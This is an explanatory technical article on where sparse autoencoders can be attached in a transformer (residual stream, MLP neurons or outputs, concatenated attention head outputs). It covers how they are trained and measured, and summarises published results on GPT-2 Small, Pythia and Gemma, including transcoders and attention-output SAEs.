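# Sparse autoencoders on attention head outputs compared with MLP and residual stream activations

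## Where a sparse autoencoder can be attached in a transformer layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. It takes a vector that the language model computes while processing text and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in French or a phrase that has occurred before. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

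A language model computes many vectors for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and a standard SAE works on only one of them. Researchers therefore have to choose a site, the place in the model whose activations the SAE will reconstruct. Every layer of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, has several candidate sites. They differ in size, in how much of the surrounding text they combine, and in how easily researchers can trace their contents back to earlier steps. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test case, is a convenient example because its dimensions are small. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer and a width of 768.

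### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer then makes two additions to that vector. An attention sublayer adds one vector of 768 numbers, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds another:

x_mid = x_pre + (attention layer output)

x_post = x_mid + (MLP output)

The x_post of one layer is the x_pre of the next. The residual stream is this running sum, kept separately for each token position from the embedding to the last layer. A final matrix then converts it into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for a later layer to access an earlier layer's results.

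They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the 412th number in the vector to mean anything by itself, and anyone looking for meaning has to look at directions.

Each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The division is mildly nonlinear. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that if we treat the standard deviation as fixed, LayerNorm becomes an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and its weights can then be merged into the next matrix.

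### One token through an attention layer

Suppose a news article has mentioned Michael Jordan once, and the token "Michael" appears again at position i. Each of the 12 heads multiplies the normalised residual vector at position i by a matrix W_Q to produce a query of 64 numbers. For every position j up to and including i, the head also multiplies the normalised residual vector at j by matrices W_K and W_V to produce a key and a value vector v_j, each of 64 numbers.

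The head scores each key by taking its dot product with the query and dividing by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax then converts these scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1, and the full set of weights is called the attention pattern. Positions after i get no weight because each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for an open-source library that exposes a model's activations, shows one layer's pattern for a 33-token text as 12 × 33 × 33 numbers, with one weight per head for each pair of positions.

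The head output z_k, for head k, is the weighted sum of that head's value vectors:

z_k = Σ_j A_ij v_j

A head's output z has 64 numbers, like the value vectors that go into it. An induction head puts most of its attention weight on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In the Michael Jordan example, such a head might put 0.9 of its weight on "Jordan". Its z at the second "Michael" would then be 0.9 times the value vector of "Jordan" plus small shares of the other tokens' value vectors. This effectively copies information about "Jordan" to the position where the model predicts the next token.

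Laying the 12 head outputs end to end gives the concatenated head output z_cat, which has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The match with the width of the residual stream is a design convention, and some models depart from it. The output projection W_O, a matrix of 768 × 768, then maps z_cat into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can cut W_O into one block per head and write the same result as a sum:

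W_O z_cat = W_O^1 z_1 + W_O^2 z_2 + … + W_O^12 z_12

Each block W_O^k has 768 rows and 64 columns, so each per-head result W_O^k z_k is a 768-dimensional vector that lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The 12 results sum to the attention layer output, and adding this output to x_pre gives x_mid.

An SAE can be trained on attention outputs before or after the projection W_O. Before W_O, the head outputs are concatenated into a vector called z_cat, in which the first 64 numbers belong to head 1, the next 64 to head 2, and so on. W_O then maps all the heads into the same 768 coordinates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on z_cat because it keeps the heads separate, though they expected to find the same features on either side of W_O.

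### The same token through the MLP

The MLP takes the normalised x_mid at position i and multiplies it by a matrix W_in to get 3,072 numbers, four times the width of the stream; Modular's *Step 01*, a programming tutorial that rebuilds GPT-2, lists this figure as the model's inner dimension. A nonlinear function g, in GPT-2 a smooth relative of the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), acts on each of these numbers separately. The results are the activations of the hidden neurons. A second matrix, W_out, maps them back to 768 numbers, and this MLP output joins the residual stream:

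n = g(W_in x_mid), MLP output = W_out n

Here x_mid stands for its normalised copy, and the formula omits constant offsets. Each neuron thus has one direction it detects and one it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Because g acts on each coordinate separately, the rotation argument does not apply to the hidden neurons. Ferrando and colleagues note that this gives the neurons a privileged basis and makes them more likely to have individual meanings than single coordinates of the residual stream.

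*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the MLP processes each position independently, while attention heads draw on the residual vectors at the current and all preceding positions. Within a head, each query, key and value vector still comes from one residual vector. The head combines positions in the weighted sum, so z_k, z_cat and the attention layer output each contain information from several positions.

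This distinction applies only to direct inputs. From the second layer on, the residual vector at "Michael" already contains whatever earlier heads copied there from other tokens, and an MLP neuron in layer 8 can respond to text from 200 tokens earlier. A feature in an MLP dictionary may therefore describe long-range context, even though the MLP cannot move information between tokens itself.

### Which steps are linear

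Written out in full, a head output is

z_k = Σ_j A_ij W_V^k LN(x_j)

where LN is the normalisation and x_j the residual vector at position j. Two things in this formula depend on the input in a nonlinear way: the weights A_ij, which come out of a softmax, and the standard deviation inside LN. Hold both at the values they took on a given text, and everything left over is matrix multiplication and addition. The head output is then a linear function of the residual vectors at the current and earlier positions, apart from constant offsets.

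Linearity matters because each x_j is itself a sum, of the embedding and of everything that earlier heads and MLPs added. A linear function of a sum is the sum of the function applied to each part. One can thus split z_k exactly into a share for each source position, and split each of those shares again among the earlier components that contributed to the residual stream there. The split carries over to features. An SAE feature on z_cat detects its pattern by a dot product with an encoder direction w, before any threshold, and Kissane and colleagues write that product as a sum over heads:

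w · z_cat = w_1 · z_1 + w_2 · z_2 + … + w_12 · z_12

where w_k is the 64-number slice of w that lines up with head k. If the total is 5.0 and head 7 supplies 4.2 of it, then head 7 accounts for 84% of that feature's pre-threshold activation on that token, with no approximation involved. They call this direct feature attribution.

Because the decomposition holds the attention pattern fixed, it can explain what a head copied from "Jordan" but not why the head attended to "Jordan". Explaining that requires analyzing the queries and keys, which determine the pattern.

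No such trick works for the MLP, because its activation function g is nonlinear. Suppose two earlier components contribute +2 and −3 to a neuron's input, and take g to be a plain ReLU for simplicity. The combined input is −1, so the neuron's activation is 0, but the first component alone would give 2 and the second alone 0. Because these separate effects don't sum to the joint effect, there is no exact way to divide the activation between the components. Kissane and colleagues ran into this limit with their tool for tracing features backwards through GPT-2 Small, which steps from attention layer to attention layer because they could not pass linearly through the MLPs. A feature trained on the MLP output does split exactly among the 3,072 hidden neurons, since the output matrix is linear, but the split cannot be carried back exactly through g, even though the input matrix is also linear.

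### Names of the sites

The terms for these attachment points are inconsistent, especially "attention output". Kissane and colleagues use "Attention Output SAEs" for dictionaries trained on z_cat. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) follow the same usage in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and their attention SAEs sit before W_O. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, also use the term "Attention Output SAEs", but they define the attention output as the vector after W_O. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses "attention output" for the output of one head, the concatenation of all heads and the output of the whole sublayer. A reader comparing numbers from two papers should therefore check the equations to see which vector each SAE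 was trained on.

The term "result" is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues use "result vector" for the activation before the output projection, which most later work calls z. In TransformerLens, the `hook_result` activation has the width of the residual stream, so it comes after the projection.

The table gives the TransformerLens names that most SAE papers and code use. A full name also contains the layer number, as in `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`. The last column refers to direct inputs, as defined above.

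| Site | Symbol | Numbers per token, GPT-2 Small | Usual library name | Positions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | x_pre | 768 | `hook_resid_pre` | one |
| Query or key of one head | query, key | 64 each | `attn.hook_q`, `attn.hook_k` | one |
| Value vector of one head | v | 64 | `attn.hook_v` | one |
| Head output | z_k | 64 | `attn.hook_z`, one head | several |
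| Concatenated head output | z_cat | 768 | `attn.hook_z`, all heads joined | several |
| Per-head result | W_O^k z_k | 768 | `attn.hook_result` | several |
| Attention layer output | W_O z_cat | 768 | `hook_attn_out` | several |
| Residual stream between the sublayers | x_mid | 768 | `hook_resid_mid` | several |
| Hidden MLP neurons | n | 3,072 | `mlp.hook_post` | one |
| MLP output | W_out n | 768 | `hook_mlp_out` | one |
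| Residual stream after the layer | x_post | 768 | `hook_resid_post` | several |

The rows for x_mid and x_post say "several" because, seen from the start of the layer, both vectors include what attention has just added.

According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the names in the table belong to an older interface. The current default follows each model's own structure, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` becomes `blocks.5.hook_out`, though a compatibility mode restores the old names. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the reference page for the new interface, lists `attn.hook_out` as the equivalent of both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. Those two vectors differ by the entire incoming residual stream, but both have 768 numbers, so checking array shapes would not catch a mix-up.

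Some architectures have additional sites. Gemma 2 also normalises the output of each sublayer before adding it to the residual stream, so "the MLP output" can mean the vector before or after that step. Lieberum and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the normalised vector.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Whatever the site, the SAE has the same form. Let x be the activation vector, with d numbers, and let M be the number of features, usually many times d. The encoder computes one activation per feature:

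f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder rebuilds the vector from those activations:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one feature's encoder direction, the pattern the feature detects. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Together, these columns form the dictionary. With d = 768 and M = 24,576, the two matrices hold about 38 million weights for a single site in a single layer.

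Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, give in its standard form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, equal to the sum of their activations times a constant λ. A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The decoder directions must have a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

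The penalty reduces the number of active features, but it also shrinks the activations that the SAE needs. Two later designs avoid this by separating whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. With a threshold of 1, for example, an input of 0.8 becomes 0, while an input of 1.2 stays at 1.2. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU throughout Gemma Scope and penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. They also call a unit of the SAE a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model is thought to represent. Most papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that the match between the two is a hypothesis.

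### Why there may be more features than dimensions

The case for giving an autoencoder more hidden units than inputs rests on superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced for neural networks. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. A 768-dimensional vector could therefore hold more than 768 features.

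Two features in one dimension show how. Suppose the first pushes a single number up and the second pushes it down, so that h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active together on only one input in 10,000. So on nearly all inputs, ReLU(h) gives f₁ exactly and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report the general result for two features in one dimension in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the features grow sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of each, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. When both features are active, they interfere, and each corrupts the reading of the other.

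The same holds in higher dimensions, where there can be far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. How many features can be recovered depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues collect results showing that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinearity, with no search, so the smaller width requirement does not automatically apply to it.

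The residual stream also combines the outputs of many components in relatively few dimensions. By the end of GPT-2 Small, 36,864 MLP neurons (3,072 in each of 12 layers) and 144 attention heads have contributed to a vector of 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues made the same calculation for a 50-layer model and called such vectors "bottleneck activations", which they expected to be unusually hard to interpret.

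The evidence that real language models work this way is indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks and left open how far it generalises. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons that respond to several unrelated things, often cited as a sign of superposition, also arise when perpendicular features are rotated away from the neuron axes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of SAE decompositions is not a direct test of the hypothesis that motivated them.

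### How researchers measure an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active per token. If three tokens activate 10, 20 and 30 features, L0 over those tokens is 20.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always predicting the average activation. An error of 15 against a baseline of 100 gives an FVU of 0.15. FVU only compares vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the language model uses the part that the SAE got wrong.

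Delta loss measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE is spliced in, so that x̂ replaces x and all later layers work with the reconstruction. If the model's loss rises from 3.00 to 3.10, delta loss is 0.10.

Loss recovered measures the same damage on a scale from 0%, the loss when the researcher replaces x with a vector of zeros, to 100%, the loss of the untouched model. If zeroing x raises the loss from 3.00 to 4.00, and replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.10, loss recovered is (4.00 − 3.10) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 90%.

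This last measure is unreliable for comparing sites. Suppose that zeroing one attention layer raises the loss to only 3.50, while zeroing the residual stream raises it to 10.00. The same delta loss of 0.10 then counts as 80% recovered at the first site and almost 99% at the second. Lieberum and colleagues observe that removing the residual stream (by substituting its mean rather than zeros) raises the loss far more than removing a single sublayer, because everything that earlier layers computed passes through it. A higher percentage for a residual stream SAE is therefore not evidence of a better dictionary.

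Dead features are those that never, or almost never, activate. If 4,096 of 16,384 features never activate on the test sample, 25% of the dictionary is counted as dead. The count depends on the sample size. A feature that activates once in five million tokens will probably be counted as dead in a test on one million tokens, but not in a test on fifty million. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead only if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, some features that had been counted as dead did activate occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the test window.

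Good values on all of these metrics do not guarantee useful features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could store every activation as its own feature, reaching an L0 of 1 with perfect reconstruction while explaining nothing. In their tests of more than 200 SAEs, the Matryoshka design was slightly worse than its rivals on sparsity and reconstruction but substantially better at keeping independent concepts in separate features. Those SAEs were all trained on residual stream activations, so the ranking may not hold for the MLP or attention.

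## Dictionaries on MLP activations and the residual stream

In September and October 2023, two groups published SAEs for language models. A group from EleutherAI and several other research organisations decomposed the residual stream, while a team at Anthropic decomposed the hidden neurons of an MLP.

### The hidden neurons of a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. They then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' post-ReLU activations from 8 billion tokens. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

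Bricken and colleagues chose the MLP because it kept them from explaining a one-layer model with an MLP, the simplest model they did not yet understand. Elhage and colleagues had already analysed a one-layer model with only attention by rewriting it in a form that needs no account of the hidden vectors, but that approach fails once the model includes an MLP with a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues also expected the MLP to use superposition. Because only linear maps and a normalisation follow the MLP in a one-layer model, they could estimate from the weights alone which next tokens each feature makes more likely.

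One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. No single neuron behaves this way. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. A dictionary for a second transformer, which was trained from a different random seed, contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature.

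To check less hand-picked cases, one of the researchers rated features and neurons on a scale with a maximum of 14, without knowing which was which. Features had a median score of 12, based on samples from their whole activation range, and neurons had a median score of 0.

The 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and the best run with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, including one for base64 strings that encode readable text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Because of it, the number of features in a dictionary is weak evidence of how many the model has.

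Towards Monosemanticity also reports a dictionary trained on a model with randomly shuffled weights. In automated scoring, a language model describes a feature and then predicts its activations from the description. This dictionary had a higher median score than the one from the trained model. Many of its features responded to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. The trained model's dictionary did better on human ratings and on its features' effects on predictions. High automated scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured the model's computation.

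### The residual stream of Pythia

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They found their training method best suited to the residual stream. Each SAE trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

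Their main test was automated scoring, which measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored higher on average than single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features of one layer 1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

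A second experiment tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. In the indirect object identification task, the model reads that Alice and Bob went to a shop and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it has to supply "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" in a second run and recorded the feature activations. They then moved the original residual stream along selected feature directions by the difference in activations between the two runs. Editing along feature directions took fewer edits than editing along PCA directions to bring the predictions close to those for the second sentence.

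The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 25 to 40. That is a delta loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs on MLP activations. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Their SAEs used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, but using separate matrices kept more features alive. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices from the start and also reset dead features during training. By April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that a revised training method, tested on both MLP and residual stream activations, left under 1% of features dead. The early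 trouble with MLPs therefore seems to have come more from the training method than from the MLP activations themselves.

### Hidden neurons or MLP outputs

An "MLP SAE" can be trained on the MLP's hidden neurons, before the output matrix W_out, or on the MLP's output, after it. Bricken and colleagues used the hidden neurons, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the MLP output as the typical choice. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of a Pythia model, then searched for circuits among all the features together.

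The MLP output is smaller than the hidden layer and contains only what the rest of the model can use. In GPT-2 Small, W_out maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space to zero. Activity in those dimensions doesn't affect later layers, but an SAE on the hidden neurons still has to reconstruct it. Features on the output also have decoder directions in the residual stream, where they can be compared directly with features from other layers. A hidden-neuron feature with decoder direction d must first be mapped through W_out, and it contributes W_out d times its activation to the stream.

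Training an SAE on the MLP output loses the neuron coordinates, which carry some meaning of their own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares circuits built from single hidden neurons with circuits built from single coordinates of the MLP output. The hidden-neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, averaged over four tasks. The paper suggests this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the output does not. This comparison concerns raw coordinates, so it does not show that SAEs work worse on the output. SAE features on hidden neurons also don't usually reduce to a few neurons. In a replication on another one-layer model, which Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found that 92% of decoder directions were spread over more than ten neurons.

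Readers can also misunderstand the word "neuron" here. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of a sparse model trained on Python code, uses it to mean one dimension of the MLP output.

### Locating the origin of a residual stream feature

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the residual stream at a layer as holding everything the model has computed about the current token up to that point. A dictionary trained on the stream is convenient for finding out whether the model represents something at a given position, because it doesn't matter which component computed it. The stream is also a convenient place to intervene, since every later layer reads from it.

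The drawback is that the SAE receives only the total. At the second "Michael" in the Michael Jordan article, for example, a feature in the layer 8 residual stream might indicate that "Jordan" comes next. The feature would look the same whether an attention head in layer 5 copied this from the earlier mention or an MLP in layer 6 derived it from the sports vocabulary nearby. If a head did copy it, the feature doesn't show which head or which source token was involved.

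Direct feature attribution can partly recover where a residual stream feature comes from. Because the stream is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier sublayers, the method can divide the feature's pre-threshold activation among them. Finding the head and the source token also requires examining the head outputs inside the attention layer that contributed most. The contributions can be hard to interpret when large positive and negative ones cancel.

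Cunningham and colleagues traced features by ablation instead. For a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts a closing parenthesis, they took 20 contexts in which it was at least half as active as its maximum. They removed each feature of the previous layer in turn and ranked them by how much the target's activation fell. They repeated the procedure to build a tree of causes. But each step spans a whole layer, so the influence may have passed through attention, the MLP, or directly along the residual stream. Many features in the tree had near-duplicates in neighbouring layers that pointed in similar directions, as one would expect if the stream carries them forward.

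*ReSAE* (2026) tries to remove such carried-over content before training. It fits a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the stream at a selected layer from the stream at an earlier one. It then subtracts the prediction and trains the SAE on the remainder, aiming for each dictionary to encode only new information. The remainder still mixes attention and MLP contributions, so the method narrows down which layer added the information but not which sublayer did.

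An MLP dictionary avoids this ambiguity because it covers only what one MLP computes. If layer 2 detects that a text is French and no later MLP writes that information again, the feature can appear in the layer 8 residual stream dictionary but not in the layer 8 MLP dictionary. An MLP dictionary therefore works poorly for listing what the model represents at a position, but it shows what a particular layer contributes better than a residual stream dictionary does.

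### Transcoders and the MLP's nonlinearity

It is also hard to connect an MLP's features to the earlier features that caused them. With SAEs before and after an MLP, one can measure how much an earlier feature affects a later one on a given text. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this effect depends on the slope of the activation function at every neuron involved, and that the slopes change with the input. For example, a feature for Polish surnames might strongly activate a later feature on one text but have no effect on another, where a feature for English surnames might activate it instead. Measuring more texts gives an average, but not a general rule for how the two features connect.

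A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and f(x) its feature activations. Each feature now detects a pattern in the residual stream before the MLP and writes a vector to the stream after it. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

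f_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i and e_j is the encoder direction of feature j. The dot product comes from the weights alone. If it is 0.4 and feature i has an activation of 3, the contribution is 1.2. On a text where feature i is inactive the contribution is 0, but the connection strength is still 0.4.

The same calculation works for token embeddings. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested a surname feature before anyone had looked at any example texts.

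Dunefsky and colleagues tested this approach by working out what a randomly chosen feature does without reading the texts that activate it. For one feature in layer 8, the contributions came from an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations with several references, and the texts that activated it most confirmed this.

On GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders matched or beat SAEs trained on MLP outputs in the trade-off between L0 and delta loss. The researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind rating of 50 transcoder features and 50 features from an SAE on the MLP's input, all from Pythia-410M, 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features were judged interpretable.

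However, the formula describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP and could produce similar outputs through a different computation. The team studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A few transcoder features in layer 10 recovered most of the model's performance, whereas it took many more neurons to do the same. But adding the 24th feature made the result much worse, and even the full transcoder fell short of the original MLP.

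### Why attention needs another method

A transcoder can imitate an MLP because the MLP processes each position independently, whereas an attention layer also uses earlier positions. For example, suppose two texts given to GPT-2 Small both have "Michael" as the tenth token, but "Jordan" appears earlier in one and "Jackson" in the other. The first attention layer's input at the tenth position is identical in both texts, but its output there can differ. A transcoder that reads only that position must produce the same output for both. Training on squared error would push that output towards an average of the possible attention outputs, which loses the information that attention brought in from earlier tokens.

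Dunefsky and colleagues leave the original attention heads in place. They hold each attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each source token contributes to a transcoder feature through each head. This identifies the head and the source token but does not break the head's output into features. A replacement for the whole attention layer would have to read several token positions, as in the multi-token transcoders that Anthropic later tested.

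### Use of the two sites in 2026

Researchers still favour the residual stream when they want to monitor or change what a model represents. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies existing SAEs to the stream after every layer of a GPT, a Gemma and a Llama model. To test a set of features, the researchers subtract the features' contributions from the original stream instead of substituting the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also uses only residual stream SAEs, on the grounds that the stream is the main route for information through the model. Using these SAEs, the researchers found that typing errors in a text activate features for unrelated concepts in GPT-2.

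Research on MLPs has shifted towards tracing computation. One approach uses transcoders, which Anthropic has extended to cross-layer versions whose features can write to several later layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead traces circuits through the MLP's hidden neurons, without a trained dictionary. Its models use an activation function that multiplies each input by a gate between 0 and 1. Fixing the gate at its value on a given text makes the function linear, much as fixing the attention pattern makes a head linear. This method needs no approximate replacement for the MLP, but the connections it finds hold only for that text. Transcoders were designed to remove this restriction.

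## Dictionaries on concatenated head outputs

Unlike transcoders, an SAE trained directly on head outputs can break them into features. Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and several colleagues developed this approach between January and June 2024. *Attention Output SAEs* (Conmy, 2024) collects the four reports they published during that time. They began with the last attention layer of a two-layer model, then studied every layer of GPT-2 Small, and later added one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

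### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE on the concatenated head outputs (z_cat) of one layer, partly to keep the heads' contributions separate. Each decoder direction therefore consists of consecutive segments, one for each head in order.

They could have kept the heads apart more strictly by training a separate SAE on each one, but decided against it because a feature might be a linear combination of several heads' outputs. For example, three heads might each supply part of a signal that the current sentence is a question. Separate dictionaries would each need a feature for their own head's part, and someone would have to notice that the three features belong together. A dictionary on z_cat can store the whole signal as one feature with three large slices. This matters if attention superposition is real, meaning that models spread one attention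 behaviour over several heads while each head serves several behaviours.

### Training results

GELU-2L has two layers with 8 heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its SAE had 16,384 features, 32 for each dimension of z_cat. The SAE trained overnight on one GPU, using activations from 2 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from code. Four times during training, the researchers reset any feature that had recently been active on fewer than one token in ten million. The finished SAE had an L0 of about 12 and recovered 87% of the loss, and 24% of its features were dead.

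*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) changed little besides the schedule for resetting features and the learning rate after each reset. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 features each, except those for layers 5 and 7, which have 49,152. Joseph Bloom trained the Gemma-2B dictionary, which has 16,384 features, using the revised loss Anthropic described in April 2024. All the training sequences were 128 tokens long, so the training activations contain nothing that a head copied from further back.

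Layers in the table are numbered from zero. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of features that human raters found interpretable.

| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Dead features | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 24% | 83% | 65.3–94.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 13% | 97% | 82.2–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 49% | 87% | 69.3–96.2% |
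| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 20% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 8% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 5% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 40% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 28% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 58% | 70% | 50.6–85.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 37% | 60% | 40.6–77.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 48% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
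| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 41% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 84% | 63% | 43.9–80.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | not given | 66% | 47.2–82.7% |

The intervals are wide because the raters looked at only 30 live features per layer. The results separate layer 4 from layer 8, whose intervals don't overlap, but aren't precise enough to rank layers 5, 6, 9 and 10. The sampling method also affected the results. In February the team rated the first 30 features of each GPT-2 Small dictionary and found 85% of the live ones in layer 9 interpretable. For the June paper, it rated 30 randomly drawn live features and found 77% interpretable.

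The intervals also don't account for errors of judgement. Two of the paper's authors rated the features, and they accepted a feature only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and throughout a sample of weaker ones. Kissane and colleagues call this a relatively high bar, but they report no blind comparison with raw coordinates of z_cat or with a dictionary trained on a randomised model. A control like the shuffled-weights dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* would have made the 80% average for GPT-2 Small easier to interpret.

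The percentages in the table cover only live features, which makes a large difference in the last layer. In layer 11, 84% of the 24,576 features are dead and 63% of the rest are interpretable, which leaves roughly 2,500 interpretable features, compared with more than 22,000 in layer 4. For its ratings, the June paper counted a feature as dead if it never activated in 100,000 inputs. Wang and colleagues later linked the many dead features in attention dictionaries to the low-dimensional subspace that attention layer outputs occupy, though they studied the vector after W_O.

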